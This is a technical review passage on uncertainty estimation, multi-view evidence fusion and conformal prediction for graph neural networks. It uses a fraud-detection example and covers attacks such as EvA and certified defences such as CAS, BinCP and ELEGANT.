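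Fuchsgruber and colleagues' method addresses the objection that uncertainty estimates on graphs depend on homophily. It scores how unfamiliar a node is but leaves the GNN's class probabilities unchanged, so it does not correct the model's confidence. A company could use the score to send strange accounts to an analyst, including some disguised fraudsters whose own records do not match their new neighbours. However, the method was tested under shifts in the data, and an attacker might find payments that make an account look normal at every layer.

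### Small and sparsely connected groups

Down-weighting uncertain nodes could also harm groups for which the model has little evidence. Suppose an account in a small group has no evidence of its own and has three neighbours, two in its own group and one in a large group. The evidence from the two in its own group points to fraud, and the evidence from the third points to "legitimate". GPN's average gives all four accounts equal weight.

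| Evidence from each neighbour in the small group | Evidence from the neighbour in the large group | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | fraud, 0.65 |
| 2 | 20 | legitimate, 0.75 |

In the second row, each member of the small group carries less evidence because the company has labelled few accounts in that group, so the neighbour from the large group determines the outcome. If the classes were swapped, an honest account would look fraudulent. Predictions for members of the small group could therefore mainly reflect the large group's behaviour.

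Some evidence suggests that poorly connected nodes receive high uncertainty. Stadler and colleagues found that 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers in CoraML were outside its largest connected component. The high uncertainty may be justified, since a model has less information about isolated papers, and Ma, Deng and Mei found that accuracy usually fell with distance from the labelled nodes. High uncertainty can protect such a group if it leads to a careful review, but it can also mean slower service, as with the lender that made its model uncertain about unwanted applicants.

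The graphs used to test these four designs mostly represent papers, products, web pages and actors. The results therefore cannot show whether down-weighting makes predictions less accurate, or confidence less reliable, for one gender or ethnic group than for another.

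## Combining several views of the graph

*A Multi-view Confidence-calibrated Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a six-page conference paper, addresses several problems that researchers usually treat separately. As its title indicates, the framework uses several views and confidence calibration to learn fair and stable representations, the same two aims as NIFTY.

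A view is one representation of a graph's nodes, such as their features, their edges or their neighbourhood at a given distance. Combining views can protect a prediction because an attack on the edges may leave the features intact. But it can also make a wrong prediction more confident if the model counts the same misleading evidence twice.

### Disagreement as a warning

Suppose the payment company compares two models. One uses only an account's own dispute share, and the other averages that share over the account and its trading partners. Two fraudsters then pay accounts with no disputes until the fraudsters' own averages drop to 0.2. One fraudster needs 14 payments and the other needs eight.

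| Fraudster's own share | Partners' shares | Features only | With edges, before | With edges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | fraud, 0.97 | fraud, 0.97 | legitimate, 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | legitimate, 0.89 | fraud, 0.80 | legitimate, 0.80 |

The fraudster with a share of 0.9 has a bad record that new payments cannot erase. The features-only model still predicts fraud, so the two models now disagree, and the company has a reason to investigate. The fraudster with a share of 0.1 has a clean record, so the models disagreed before the attack, and the payments made them agree on the wrong answer. Checking for disagreement can therefore reveal some attacks, but it misses attacks like this one.

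The company also needs a rule for turning two answers into one, and the usual rules can hide the disagreement.

### Dempster's rule

Many multi-view methods use evidential models, so each view has a belief $b_k$ for every class and an uncertainty $u$. Qin, Feng and Zhang, in *Multi-view Learning via Trusted Pairwise Entity Energy*, give a common way to fuse two views, a reduced form of Dempster's rule of combination:

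$$b_k = \frac{b_k^1 b_k^2 + b_k^1 u^2 + b_k^2 u^1}{1 - C}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1 u^2}{1 - C}, \qquad C = \sum_{i \neq j} b_i^1 b_j^2$$

The superscripts 1 and 2 mark the views and are not powers. $C$ measures conflict by multiplying one view's belief in each class by the other view's beliefs in different classes. Dividing by $1 - C$ makes the fused beliefs and uncertainty add up to 1 again, but it also removes the conflict from the result.

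Suppose two views each have a belief of 0.8 in fraud, a belief of 0.1 in legitimate and an uncertainty of 0.1. With two classes, the probability of fraud is the belief in fraud plus half the uncertainty, or 0.85. The conflict between the views is 0.16, so the fused belief in fraud is 0.80/0.84 ≈ 0.95 and the fused uncertainty is 0.01/0.84 ≈ 0.01. The probability of fraud rises to 0.96.

It rises because the rule multiplies the ratios from the two views. In each view, the belief in fraud would be 0.9 if all the uncertainty went to fraud, and the belief in "legitimate" would be 0.2 if it all went to that class. Each ratio is therefore 4.5 to 1 in favour of fraud, and their product is about 20 to 1.

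Raising confidence when the views agree is reasonable if they make independent errors. If half of all accounts are fraudulent and each view is right 85% of the time, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so they are right 97% of the time when they agree. But if both views come from the same attacked graph and always make the same errors, they are still right only 85% of the time when they agree, and a confidence of 0.96 is 11 percentage points too high. Qin and colleagues define the rule for independent beliefs, but two views of one graph are rarely independent.

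Now suppose the views disagree, with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.1 in one and 0.1 and 0.8 in the other. The conflict is 0.65 and the fused probability is 0.5, which is sensible for two equally reliable views. However, the uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.03 despite the disagreement. If the company sends only accounts with high uncertainty to an analyst, it will skip this one.

### Adding or averaging the evidence

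Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, use cumulative fusion instead, which adds up the evidence from $L$ views:

$$\hat{e}_k = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e_k^{\ell}$$

They object that Dempster's rule can give counterintuitive results and cannot handle complete contradiction. For example, one view might have a belief of 0.99 in class A and 0.01 in class B, while another has 0.99 in class C and 0.01 in class B. With no uncertainty in either view, the rule puts all the fused belief in class B, even though each view's belief in B was only 0.01. This objection matters less for evidential models, because a finite amount of evidence always leaves some uncertainty. In the example, moving 0.01 of belief from A in the first view and from C in the second to uncertainty cuts the fused belief in B from 100% to 1.5%.

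Qin and colleagues also define a combination rule that averages the Dirichlet parameters of the two views. For each of the three rules, the table gives the predicted class and its probability, with the uncertainty in brackets.

| Views | Dempster's rule | Cumulative fusion | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| fraud 0.85 and fraud 0.85 | fraud, 0.96 (0.01) | fraud, 0.87 (0.05) | fraud, 0.85 (0.10) |
| fraud 0.85 and legitimate 0.85 | tie, 0.50 (0.03) | tie, 0.50 (0.05) | tie, 0.50 (0.10) |
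| fraud 0.85 and legitimate 0.97 | legitimate, 0.85 (0.01) | legitimate, 0.84 (0.02) | legitimate, 0.83 (0.03) |

In these examples, a view with a probability of 0.85 has 16 units of evidence for its favoured class and 2 for the other. Cumulative fusion adds the evidence from two such views, giving 32 and 4 units and a probability of about 0.87. This is two points too high if the views are copies, where the correct probability is still 0.85, and ten points too low if they are independent, where it is 0.97. No fixed rule suits both cases, because one cannot tell from the beliefs alone whether the views are independent.

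In the last row, the fraudster has paid well-known honest accounts, so the edge view has 96 units of evidence for "legitimate" and 2 for fraud. This evidence outweighs the intact feature view under every rule, so the result looks like an ordinary confident prediction even though the views contradict each other.

Chen, Li and colleagues prove that cumulative fusion never leaves more uncertainty than the most certain view had, and they present this as an advantage. It also means that conflict can never raise the uncertainty. They prove a limit on the harm from adding a bad view as well. If the good view has a belief $b$ in the true class and an uncertainty $u_g$, and the added view has an uncertainty $u_a$, the belief falls by at most

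$$\frac{b}{1 + u_a/u_g}$$

In the last row of the table, this limit is 0.8/(1 + 0.02/0.1) = 0.67, and the actual fall is 0.65. If the attacked view had an uncertainty of 0.5, the limit would be 0.13. The guarantee is strong only when the good view is much more certain than the attacked view, and an attacker who can add evidence can make the attacked view the more certain one.

*Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (Xu, Si and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different rule for contradictory views, such as a food item whose text suggests a sauce while the other views show a burger. A later paper on multi-view GNNs, RSEA-MVGNN, cites its proof that uncertainty rises when views conflict.

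### Weighting views by estimated quality

That paper, Chen, Shi and Chen (2024), in *RSEA-MVGNN*, gives each view a weight based on its estimated quality:

$$p_j = \frac{\text{Var}(b^j)}{u^j}$$

Here $b^j$ lists view $j$'s beliefs and $u^j$ is its uncertainty. A view gets a high weight if it clearly favours one class and has low uncertainty. The model multiplies each view's representation by its weight, then combines the results.

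This works if a damaged view looks uncertain. In the last row of the table, however, the attacked edge view is misleading but would get a weight of 11.0, while the intact feature view would get 1.2. A view with a belief of 0.45 in each of two classes would get a weight of zero, even though strong evidence for both classes is a reason for caution.

RSEA-MVGNN also strengthens some edges within each view before combining the views. It selects nodes with many connections and varied features, and raises all their edges to the highest weight in the graph. To keep the selection diverse, it lowers the priority of nodes similar to those already chosen. It continues selecting nodes and strengthening their edges as long as the estimated uncertainty does not rise. An attacker who adds edges to a node could raise that node's priority and so give the new edges more weight. The stopping rule would not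 prevent this if the misleading evidence from those edges also lowered the estimated uncertainty.

Chen, Shi and Chen tested the model on five datasets, including brain scans, proteins and bicycle traffic. The largest gain in classification was on the bicycle data, where each of the 72 cases has a weekday, a weekend and a monthly view. With 60% of the cases used for training, the model had an average F1 over the classes of 62%, compared with 48% for the next best method, though the model's score varied by about nine points between runs.

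For a dataset of 41,127 molecules, the second view is a copy of the first. This would be a good test of double counting, because two copies always agree without adding information. But the experiments measure F1 and clustering quality, which do not show whether confidence became too high. The classification results also come from a separate classifier trained on the final representations, so the model's beliefs and uncertainties are not the confidence of the tested predictions. The main experiments do not include attacks.

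### EFGNN

EFGNN, the model from Chen, Li and colleagues, treats neighbourhoods at different distances as views, because the best distance varies by class. On Citeseer, the probability of the true class was highest with two layers for one class and with ten for another. A very deep GCN did not solve this, because its class probabilities became almost equal with 16 or 32 layers.

EFGNN first averages the features over the graph several times, without learned weights. After each round, a node's features summarise a wider neighbourhood, and EFGNN keeps every version as a view. During training it randomly blanks out some of this information so that the model does not depend too heavily on any one distance. The same small neural network then converts each view into evidence, and cumulative fusion adds the evidence together.

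These views share most of their edges, so a structural attack can affect many of them at once. The sum in the printed formula starts after one round of averaging, which leaves out the only view that uses no edges. Suppose an attack gives each of eight views 2 units of evidence for fraud and 16 for legitimacy. Cumulative fusion double-counts the overlapping evidence, which raises the confidence in the wrong answer only from 0.85 to 0.88 but cuts the uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.014.

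### Dissonance and the penalty on wrong evidence

EFGNN's main training loss is the expected NLL. Chen, Li and colleagues call it evidence cross-entropy and abbreviate it to ECE, but it is unrelated to expected calibration error. They add two terms to this loss.

One is dissonance, a measure of how evenly the beliefs are divided between classes:

$$\text{Diss} = \sum_{j} b_j \, \frac{\sum_{q \neq j} b_q \, \text{Bal}(b_q, b_j)}{\sum_{q \neq j} b_q}, \qquad \text{Bal}(b_q, b_j) = 1 - \frac{|b_q - b_j|}{b_q + b_j}$$

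The balance is zero if either belief is zero. The published formula has a wrong index, but this version reproduces the paper's examples. With three classes, the dissonance is 0.09 for Dirichlet parameters of 21, 2 and 2, and 0.83 for parameters of 6, 6 and 6. It is only 0.09 when all three parameters are 1.1, because there is hardly any evidence to conflict.

For two classes, the formula simplifies to twice the smaller belief. A single view with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.1 has a dissonance of 0.2. After cumulative fusion of two opposed views, the dissonance is 0.95, which indicates conflict even though the uncertainty is low. Dissonance is a weaker sign of conflict when one view overrides the other. In the last row of the earlier table, it is 0.31 after cumulative fusion, not far above that of an ordinary single view.

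EFGNN also minimises dissonance during training to make predictions more confident. The model can lower dissonance by finding better evidence, producing less evidence overall, or favouring one class too strongly. A developer could still use dissonance as a warning after training, but the model has learned to keep it low.

The other added term penalises evidence for wrong classes. It sets the true class's evidence to zero and measures how far the remaining distribution is from one with no evidence at all. With two classes and $e$ units of evidence for the wrong one, the penalty is

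$$\ln(1 + e) - \frac{e}{1 + e}$$

The penalty for confident errors is 0.43 for 2 units of wrong evidence, 1.89 for 16 and 3.59 for 96. Chen, Li and colleagues chose its weight from values between 0.01 and 0.1. They also tried weights up to 1, but accuracy was low when the weights of the two added terms were too large. With a weight of 0.1 and 2 units of evidence for the true class, raising the wrong evidence from 16 to 96 units increases the main loss by 1.6 and the weighted penalty by only 0.17. At such weights, the main loss therefore discourages confident errors more than the penalty does. The main loss and the penalty both need true labels, so neither can correct an error on an unlabelled account that someone attacks later.

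### EFGNN's results

The table gives accuracy in percent for EFGNN and for versions without one of its parts. The version without fusion uses only the most distant neighbourhood. The row for the best single distance gives the highest accuracy for each graph across nine distances, including zero, so the distance was chosen after the results were known.

| Version | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Amazon Computers | Amazon Photo |
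|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 85.2 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 93.8 |
| No penalty on wrong evidence | 84.1 | 71.7 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 93.6 |
| No dissonance term | 83.8 | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 93.1 |
| No fusion | 82.0 | 71.3 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 87.7 |
| Best single distance | 83.3 | 72.5 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 92.9 |
| Features only | 71.9 | 64.0 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 88.2 |

Removing fusion lowers accuracy by six points on the Amazon graphs, but most of that loss comes from relying on the most distant neighbourhood. Fusion is 0.5 to 1.9 points more accurate than the best single distance. Its practical advantage is that the developer does not have to choose a distance. EFGNN also stays accurate when the range is far too long. With 64 rounds of averaging on Cora, it reached 85.4%, compared with 28.7% for a GCN with 64 layers.

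An edge attack could leave the accuracy in the features-only row intact. On Cora, EFGNN reached 71.9% accuracy from features alone, while Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy to 53.1% in the tests of kernel-complexity edge removal. The two experiments used different settings, but the comparison suggests that a features-only view could be a useful fallback.

EFGNN's uncertainty was informative on unaltered graphs, since accuracy rose on five datasets when Chen, Li and colleagues kept only the predictions with low uncertainty. They also found that the fused prediction always had the lowest uncertainty and the highest accuracy. The higher accuracy supports the method, but the lower uncertainty doesn't, because adding evidence always reduces uncertainty.

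The paper's abstract describes EFGNN as robust to potential attacks, but the experiments do not test this. They add Gaussian noise to the features of test nodes, and the model's uncertainty usually rises. As with GPN, a test with random noise is weak evidence about attacks, and this one does not change the edges. The experiments also compare EFGNN with CaGCN, a method for correcting confidence, but only on accuracy, and they do not report expected calibration error.

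### Multi-view models for fairness

Other multi-view models aim to reduce bias between groups. FairMIB, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, separates three possible sources of bias:

- The feature view has no edges.
- The structural view keeps the edges but gives every node the same features.
- The diffusion view spreads the features over several steps, after giving more weight to nodes whose features are unusual for their group.

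For example, if a woman's features suggest only a 20% chance that she is a woman, the diffusion view multiplies her features by five. This is meant to balance the influence of the two groups before their features spread through the graph.

FairMIB compresses each view and is designed to keep information about the label that the sensitive attribute doesn't already provide. It also uses a contrastive loss, which makes a node's representations in different views more similar to each other than to those of other nodes. The table shows results in percent, first for a GCN and then for FairMIB.

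| Measure | German credit | Recidivism | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 73.5 → 65.6 | 87.4 → 89.2 | 72.8 → 73.5 |
| Accuracy | 71.0 → 70.2 | 82.6 → 85.6 | 74.0 → 78.6 |
| Statistical parity gap | 33.8 → 0.4 | 6.9 → 1.2 | 12.5 → 0.4 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 25.7 → 0.2 | 5.6 → 1.2 | 10.6 → 0.2 |

The recidivism result is impressive because both gaps shrank while accuracy and AUROC improved. The German credit result is much weaker because accuracy and F1 are again about the same as those of a model that labels every client a good risk, and AUROC fell by eight points.

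The views also contribute different information. On Pokec-z, part of a social network, removing the structural view raised the parity gap by more than 380%, from 0.7 points to over three. On the credit default dataset, removing the diffusion view harmed fairness most.

However, the contrastive loss makes disagreement between the views less useful as a warning. If a fraudster's features suggest fraud but the edges suggest legitimacy, the loss trains the model to make the two representations more alike. This can remove noise that affects only one view, but it can also remove the sign of an attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, dropping this loss made the predictions less fair, so a developer may have to choose between reducing bias and keeping the warning.

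*Multi-view graph neural network for fair representation learning* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MVFGNN, which combines the original graph, a diffusion view and a feature view according to their structural similarity. The model then trains against an adversary to remove sensitive information from the result. An attack on the edges would affect both the original and diffusion views, so these two could outweigh the feature view if the fusion favours views that resemble each other.

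Neither model's published evaluation shows whether its confidence is reliable. Liu and colleagues compare methods by AUROC, F1, accuracy and the two group gaps, and the MVFGNN abstract mentions only fairness and accuracy. FairMIB might do better on group calibration than methods that hide the sensitive attribute entirely, because its final classifier receives that attribute during training and could learn scores that match each group's base rate.

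### When fusion helps

Combining views improves confidence only to the extent that they fail separately. In the earlier example, two views with independent errors were right 97% of the time when they agreed. Now suppose a single attack fools both views on 10% of accounts, and their other errors remain independent. Each view is still right 85% of the time, but when they agree they are right only 89% of the time, and Dempster's rule would give many of these predictions a confidence of 0.96.

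A company could measure this by simulating attacks on labelled accounts and checking how often the views are right when they agree. It could then set the confidence from that result instead of assuming the views are independent. The views should also differ in what an attacker has to change to fool them. A features-only model and an edge-based model differ more in this way than neighbourhoods at eight distances do, although an edge-based model usually uses the features too.

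The conflict $C$ also has to stay visible, most simply by keeping each view's prediction and recording $C$ before Dempster's rule divides it out. In the earlier examples, $C$ is 0.16 for two identical views and 0.65 for two opposed ones. When the attacked edge view overrides the feature view, $C$ is 0.77, even though the fused uncertainty is only 0.01. A company that reviewed every account with a conflict above 0.5 would catch this case, but it would miss the fraudster with a clean record, whose views agree after the attack.

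Reviewing conflicts could also let fraudsters delay a freeze. A fraudster who expects an automatic freeze could create a conflict on purpose so that the case goes to an analyst instead.

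## Prediction sets with guarantees under attack and across groups

Combining views and the other repairs try to produce one trustworthy confidence value. Conformal prediction instead gives the payment company a set of classes, such as "fraud" alone or both "fraud" and "legitimate". It guarantees that the set contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The actual rate is called the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but an attack can break it, and it applies to all accounts together rather than to each group.

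### The procedure

Conformal prediction needs calibration nodes whose labels the model did not use in training. For each of these nodes it computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true class fits the model's output. The simplest choice is one minus the probability of the true class:

$$a_i = 1 - p_{i,\,y_i}$$

With $n$ calibration nodes and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the nonconformity score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. The set for a new node $v$ contains every class that fits at least that well:

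$$C(v) = \{k : 1 - p_{v,k} \le \hat{q}\}$$

For 99 calibration accounts and 90% coverage, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest nonconformity score. If a new account is no different in kind from the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% probability of ranking in the first 90, and the prediction set contains the true class exactly when it does.

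If the 90th smallest value is 0.70, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. An account with a fraud score of 0.80 gets a set containing only "fraud", and one with a score of 0.60 gets both classes.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage from a single set can be higher or lower. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) gives the distribution of this coverage. With 99 calibration nodes and unlimited test nodes, the standard deviation is three percentage points, so a company aiming for 90% could easily get 87%.

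The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy, which affects only the size of the sets. Even random nonconformity scores would give valid sets, but these would be too large to be useful. The simple score above tends to cover easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely. A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities of all classes ranked above the true one, plus a random fraction of the true class's own probability. For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the second class is the true one and the random fraction is 0.5, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

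### When the guarantee holds on a graph

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the calibration nodes and the new node would not change their joint distribution. This is a weaker condition than independence, so linked accounts can meet it even though they are not independent. It holds if the company draws its calibration accounts at random from the same pool as the accounts it will classify and the model treats both alike.

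As the graph grows, new accounts and payments change the representations of old accounts through message passing, so the company also has to recompute the calibration scores on the current graph. If it uses calibration scores from last month's graph, they may no longer be exchangeable with the scores of new accounts.

The condition can also fail without an attack. Analysts usually investigate suspicious accounts first, so the labelled accounts are not a random sample, and a threshold fitted to them may be wrong for the other accounts.

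An attacker breaks exchangeability by altering only some accounts. In the running example, the fraudster starts with a fraud score of 0.80 and pays accounts that have no disputes, while the company keeps its threshold at 0.70.

| New payments | Fraud score | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | fraud |
| 1 | 0.64 | fraud, legitimate |
| 4 | 0.33 | fraud, legitimate |
| 5 | 0.28 | legitimate |
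| 8 | 0.20 | legitimate |

The predicted label changes after three payments, but the prediction set still contains "fraud" after four. From the fifth payment on, the set wrongly excludes "fraud" and looks as definite as it did before the attack.

### EvA's attack on coverage

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, attack coverage directly. Most structural attacks follow gradients, which indicate how a small change in each edge would affect a loss. Coverage has no useful gradient because it depends on sorting scores and comparing them with a threshold. EvA therefore uses a genetic algorithm:

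1. It creates many random lists of edge changes, each within the budget.
2. It applies each list to the graph and measures the result, such as the coverage.
3. It keeps the most damaging lists and splices parts of them together to make new ones.
4. It replaces a few of the changes at random and repeats the process.

The random changes always involve at least one node under attack, since distant edges would waste the budget. In most experiments EvA ran 500 rounds with 1,024 lists, or about half a million altered graphs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries may be unrealistic for some attackers. Measuring coverage also requires true labels, which a real attacker might have to guess.

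To reduce coverage, the attack has to affect test nodes and calibration nodes differently. If it raised every nonconformity score by 0.2, the threshold would rise from 0.70 to 0.90 and coverage would stay at 90%, although the prediction sets would be larger. If it raised only the test nodes' scores, the true class would drop out of the prediction set for every test node whose score started between 0.50 and 0.70. The attacker does not know which nodes the company will use for calibration, so EvA treats all the unlabelled nodes as the calibration set, since the company's random selection should behave much like the full set.

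In the published plots for CoraML, coverage drops quickly as the attack budget grows, but more slowly for a GCN with adversarial training. A second version of the attack enlarges the prediction sets instead, and it works on both models. Both larger sets and a calibration attack that lowers confidence give a payment company's analysts more cases to review.

EvA is a stronger attack than PRBCD, the best earlier gradient attack. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on CoraML, in percent, under both attacks. Its accuracy was 81.1% before any attack. The budget is a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes.

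| Budget | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 |

Adversarial training with PRBCD raised accuracy under EvA at the 10% budget from 42.0% to only 49.1%. These figures measure accuracy, not coverage, but they suggest that testing only with gradient attacks can make a model look much safer than it is.

### Restoring the guarantee within a budget

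Robust conformal methods calculate how far an attack could move a class's probability and widen the prediction sets to allow for it. Suppose the ordinary set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30, and an attack cannot lower such a probability below 0.15. The wider set then includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the ordinary set contains the true class 90% of the time on unaltered data, the wider set contains it under attack in all of those cases. Coverage is therefore at least 90% under attack, and higher without one.

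The bound comes from randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and averages the results. Small changes to the input barely change this average, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs overlap. If the average probability of a class is $p$, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's changes have a combined length of at most $r$, the average cannot fall below

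$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $r = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, an average of 0.30 can fall to 0.15, as in the example.

An earlier method, RSCP, uses only this average. CAS, from Zargarbashi and colleagues, uses the whole distribution of results over the noisy copies. If every copy gives the class a probability between 0.25 and 0.35, the average cannot fall below 0.25, because noise around the altered input reaches the same inputs, only with different frequencies. CAS divides the range of probabilities at points $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_m$, with $b_0 = 0$, and applies the bound at each point:

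$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} (b_j - b_{j-1})\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s_j) - r/\sigma\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of copies with a probability of at least $b_j$. With the higher bound, the company doesn't need to widen its sets as much.

The usefulness of any such guarantee depends on its budget. Suppose the company in the running example wants protection against eight new payments of any kind. If an account has no other connections, its probability of being legitimate could drop from 0.30 to 0.02 if all its new partners had a dispute share of 1. The company would have to include every class with a probability of at least 0.02. Since the model's fraud score never falls below 0.06, every set would contain fraud, and nearly all would contain both classes.

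### Altered calibration data

An attacker can also alter the calibration nodes to make the threshold too low. With 99 calibration accounts, a simple defence against up to three altered ones is to use the 93rd smallest value instead of the 90th, because three changes can move the true 90th value by at most three places. CAS gets a tighter threshold from an optimisation problem that also accounts for how far each value could have moved.

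Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, by changing the labels of a few calibration images. The coverage columns are in percent, and the set sizes are for CAS with unaltered labels.

| Altered labels | Ordinary coverage | CAS coverage | Average classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 1.62 |

Prediction sets protected against slightly altered pixels were larger when the attacker could change every calibration image, averaging 3.2 classes for changes of up to 0.12 and 7.3 for changes of up to 0.25. If the attacker could change only three images, the average stayed below two.

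On a graph, altering one edge can alter many calibration nodes. For example, one payment to a well-connected account changes the averages of all that account's partners within two rounds of message passing, and several of those partners may be calibration accounts.

### One certificate instead of many

CAS takes a lot of computation because it uses about 10,000 noisy copies of each input. The copies give an estimate of the true average, and a valid guarantee has to allow for the error in that estimate. If each estimate has a 0.1% chance of missing by more than the margin, a standard margin is 0.02 for 10,000 copies but 0.16 for 150. In one test on images, the method ran more than three times as fast when it calculated bounds for the calibration points instead of for every class of each test point, but it still needs the copies.

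*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the computation with BinCP, which turns each noisy result into a pass or a fail. A class passes in a noisy copy of an account if its probability is above a cut-off. With 99 calibration accounts, the company could choose the highest cut-off at which, for at least 90 accounts, the true class passes in at least 60% of the copies. For a new account, the prediction set includes every class that passes in at least 60% of the copies.

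With $r/\sigma = 0.5$ as before, an attack can, by the formula, lower that share from 60% to 40%, so the company accepts any class that passes in at least 40% of the copies. The company does this calculation once for all accounts, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration point. Pass counts also allow an exact statistical margin, which is usually narrower than the margin for averages.

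BinCP produced small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies, while CAS's sets grew significantly with fewer than 2,000. The difference was larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With 2,000 copies and a target of 90%, CAS put every class in every set once it allowed for estimation error, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski lowered the target to 85% to compare the two methods.

### What the graph experiments cover

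Both studies include one graph, CoraML, where the attacker changes node features rather than edges. The features record which words a paper contains. Because Gaussian noise does not suit such features, the methods delete each word with 60% probability and add each missing word with 1% probability.

Under this noise, an attacker who can delete three words can reduce a class's pass share from 60% to 2%, but from 90% only to 55%. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore required a 90% share on CoraML instead of the 60% they used for images. Their largest attack budget was one added and three deleted words, in papers described by 1,433 possible words. BinCP produced smaller sets than CAS, and extra noisy copies made almost no difference to BinCP.

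CAS's sets on CoraML were often half or a third the size of RSCP's at larger budgets. But Zargarbashi and colleagues did not allow for estimation error in this comparison, so its guarantee is exact only with an unlimited number of copies.

Neither experiment protects against EvA, which changes edges. The same kind of noise can apply to edges, but it has to be much weaker. CoraML has 2,810 papers and about 8,000 edges, so adding each missing edge with a probability of 1% would create about 39,000 false ones. A guarantee for edges would also have to allow for changes to test and calibration nodes at the same time. Zargarbashi and colleagues show how to combine the two kinds of protection, but the resulting sets are larger.

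The experiments also assume that the model saw the whole clean graph in training. A model could then be perfectly robust by memorising that graph, but it could not do this when new accounts keep arriving. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that they do not address a realistic threat to growing graphs.

### Equal coverage across groups

Overall coverage can hide low coverage in one group. If 80% of accounts belong to group A and have 95% coverage, and the rest belong to group B and have 70%, overall coverage is 90%. Robust methods have the same weakness, because widening every set does not make coverage equal across groups. A guarantee for every possible account is impossible without strong assumptions, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note, but a guarantee for each of a few known groups is feasible.

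The company can run the procedure separately for each group, using only that group's calibration accounts. If accounts are exchangeable within the group, the same argument about positions gives 90% coverage there. This holds even with message passing, provided the GNN treats the group's calibration and test accounts alike. Equal coverage, unlike equal average scores, is compatible with different base rates because the sets can differ in size.

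However, larger sets can be unfair. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 in group A and 0.85 in group B, where the model is less accurate. An account with a fraud score of 0.70 then gets a set containing only "fraud" in group A, but both classes in group B. If the company acts automatically on single-class sets, members of group B wait for an analyst more often, but they are also less likely to lose access to their money through an automatic error.

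Small groups create a harder problem. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the value at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$. With nine calibration accounts this is the ninth, the largest value available. With eight it is still the ninth, which does not exist, so the only valid set contains every class. In general, a group needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

calibration nodes, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Even nine give an unreliable result. The average coverage is 90%, but about 13% of calibration sets of this size would give less than 80%.

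Zargarbashi and colleagues used 100 to 150 calibration nodes on CoraML. In a set that size, a group making up 5% of the population would have only five to eight members, too few for its own 90% guarantee. Dividing people by gender, age and ethnicity at once quickly produces such groups. The company could merge similar groups, but the guarantee would then apply only to the merged group as a whole.

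The same problem affects rare classes such as fraud. Giving every account a prediction set containing only "legitimate" can meet the overall target while missing every fraud. A separate threshold for each true class would prevent this, but the company would need at least nine confirmed frauds for calibration, and more for a stable result.

### ELEGANT's guarantee on bias

*Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee about bias rather than coverage. Its method, ELEGANT, works with any trained GNN without retraining it. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change the features and edges of certain vulnerable nodes at test time. Whoever deploys the model chooses a limit on the statistical parity gap or the equal opportunity gap, and ELEGANT calculates how large an attack must be before it could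 push the gap over that limit.

ELEGANT adds noise to the vulnerable nodes and checks whether the gap over all test nodes stays below the limit. If this check succeeds with probability $P_{\max}$ and fails with probability $P_{\min}$, the majority result cannot change for feature changes with a combined length of up to

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(P_{\max}) - \Phi^{-1}(P_{\min})\Big)$$

With a success rate of 95% and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 0.82.

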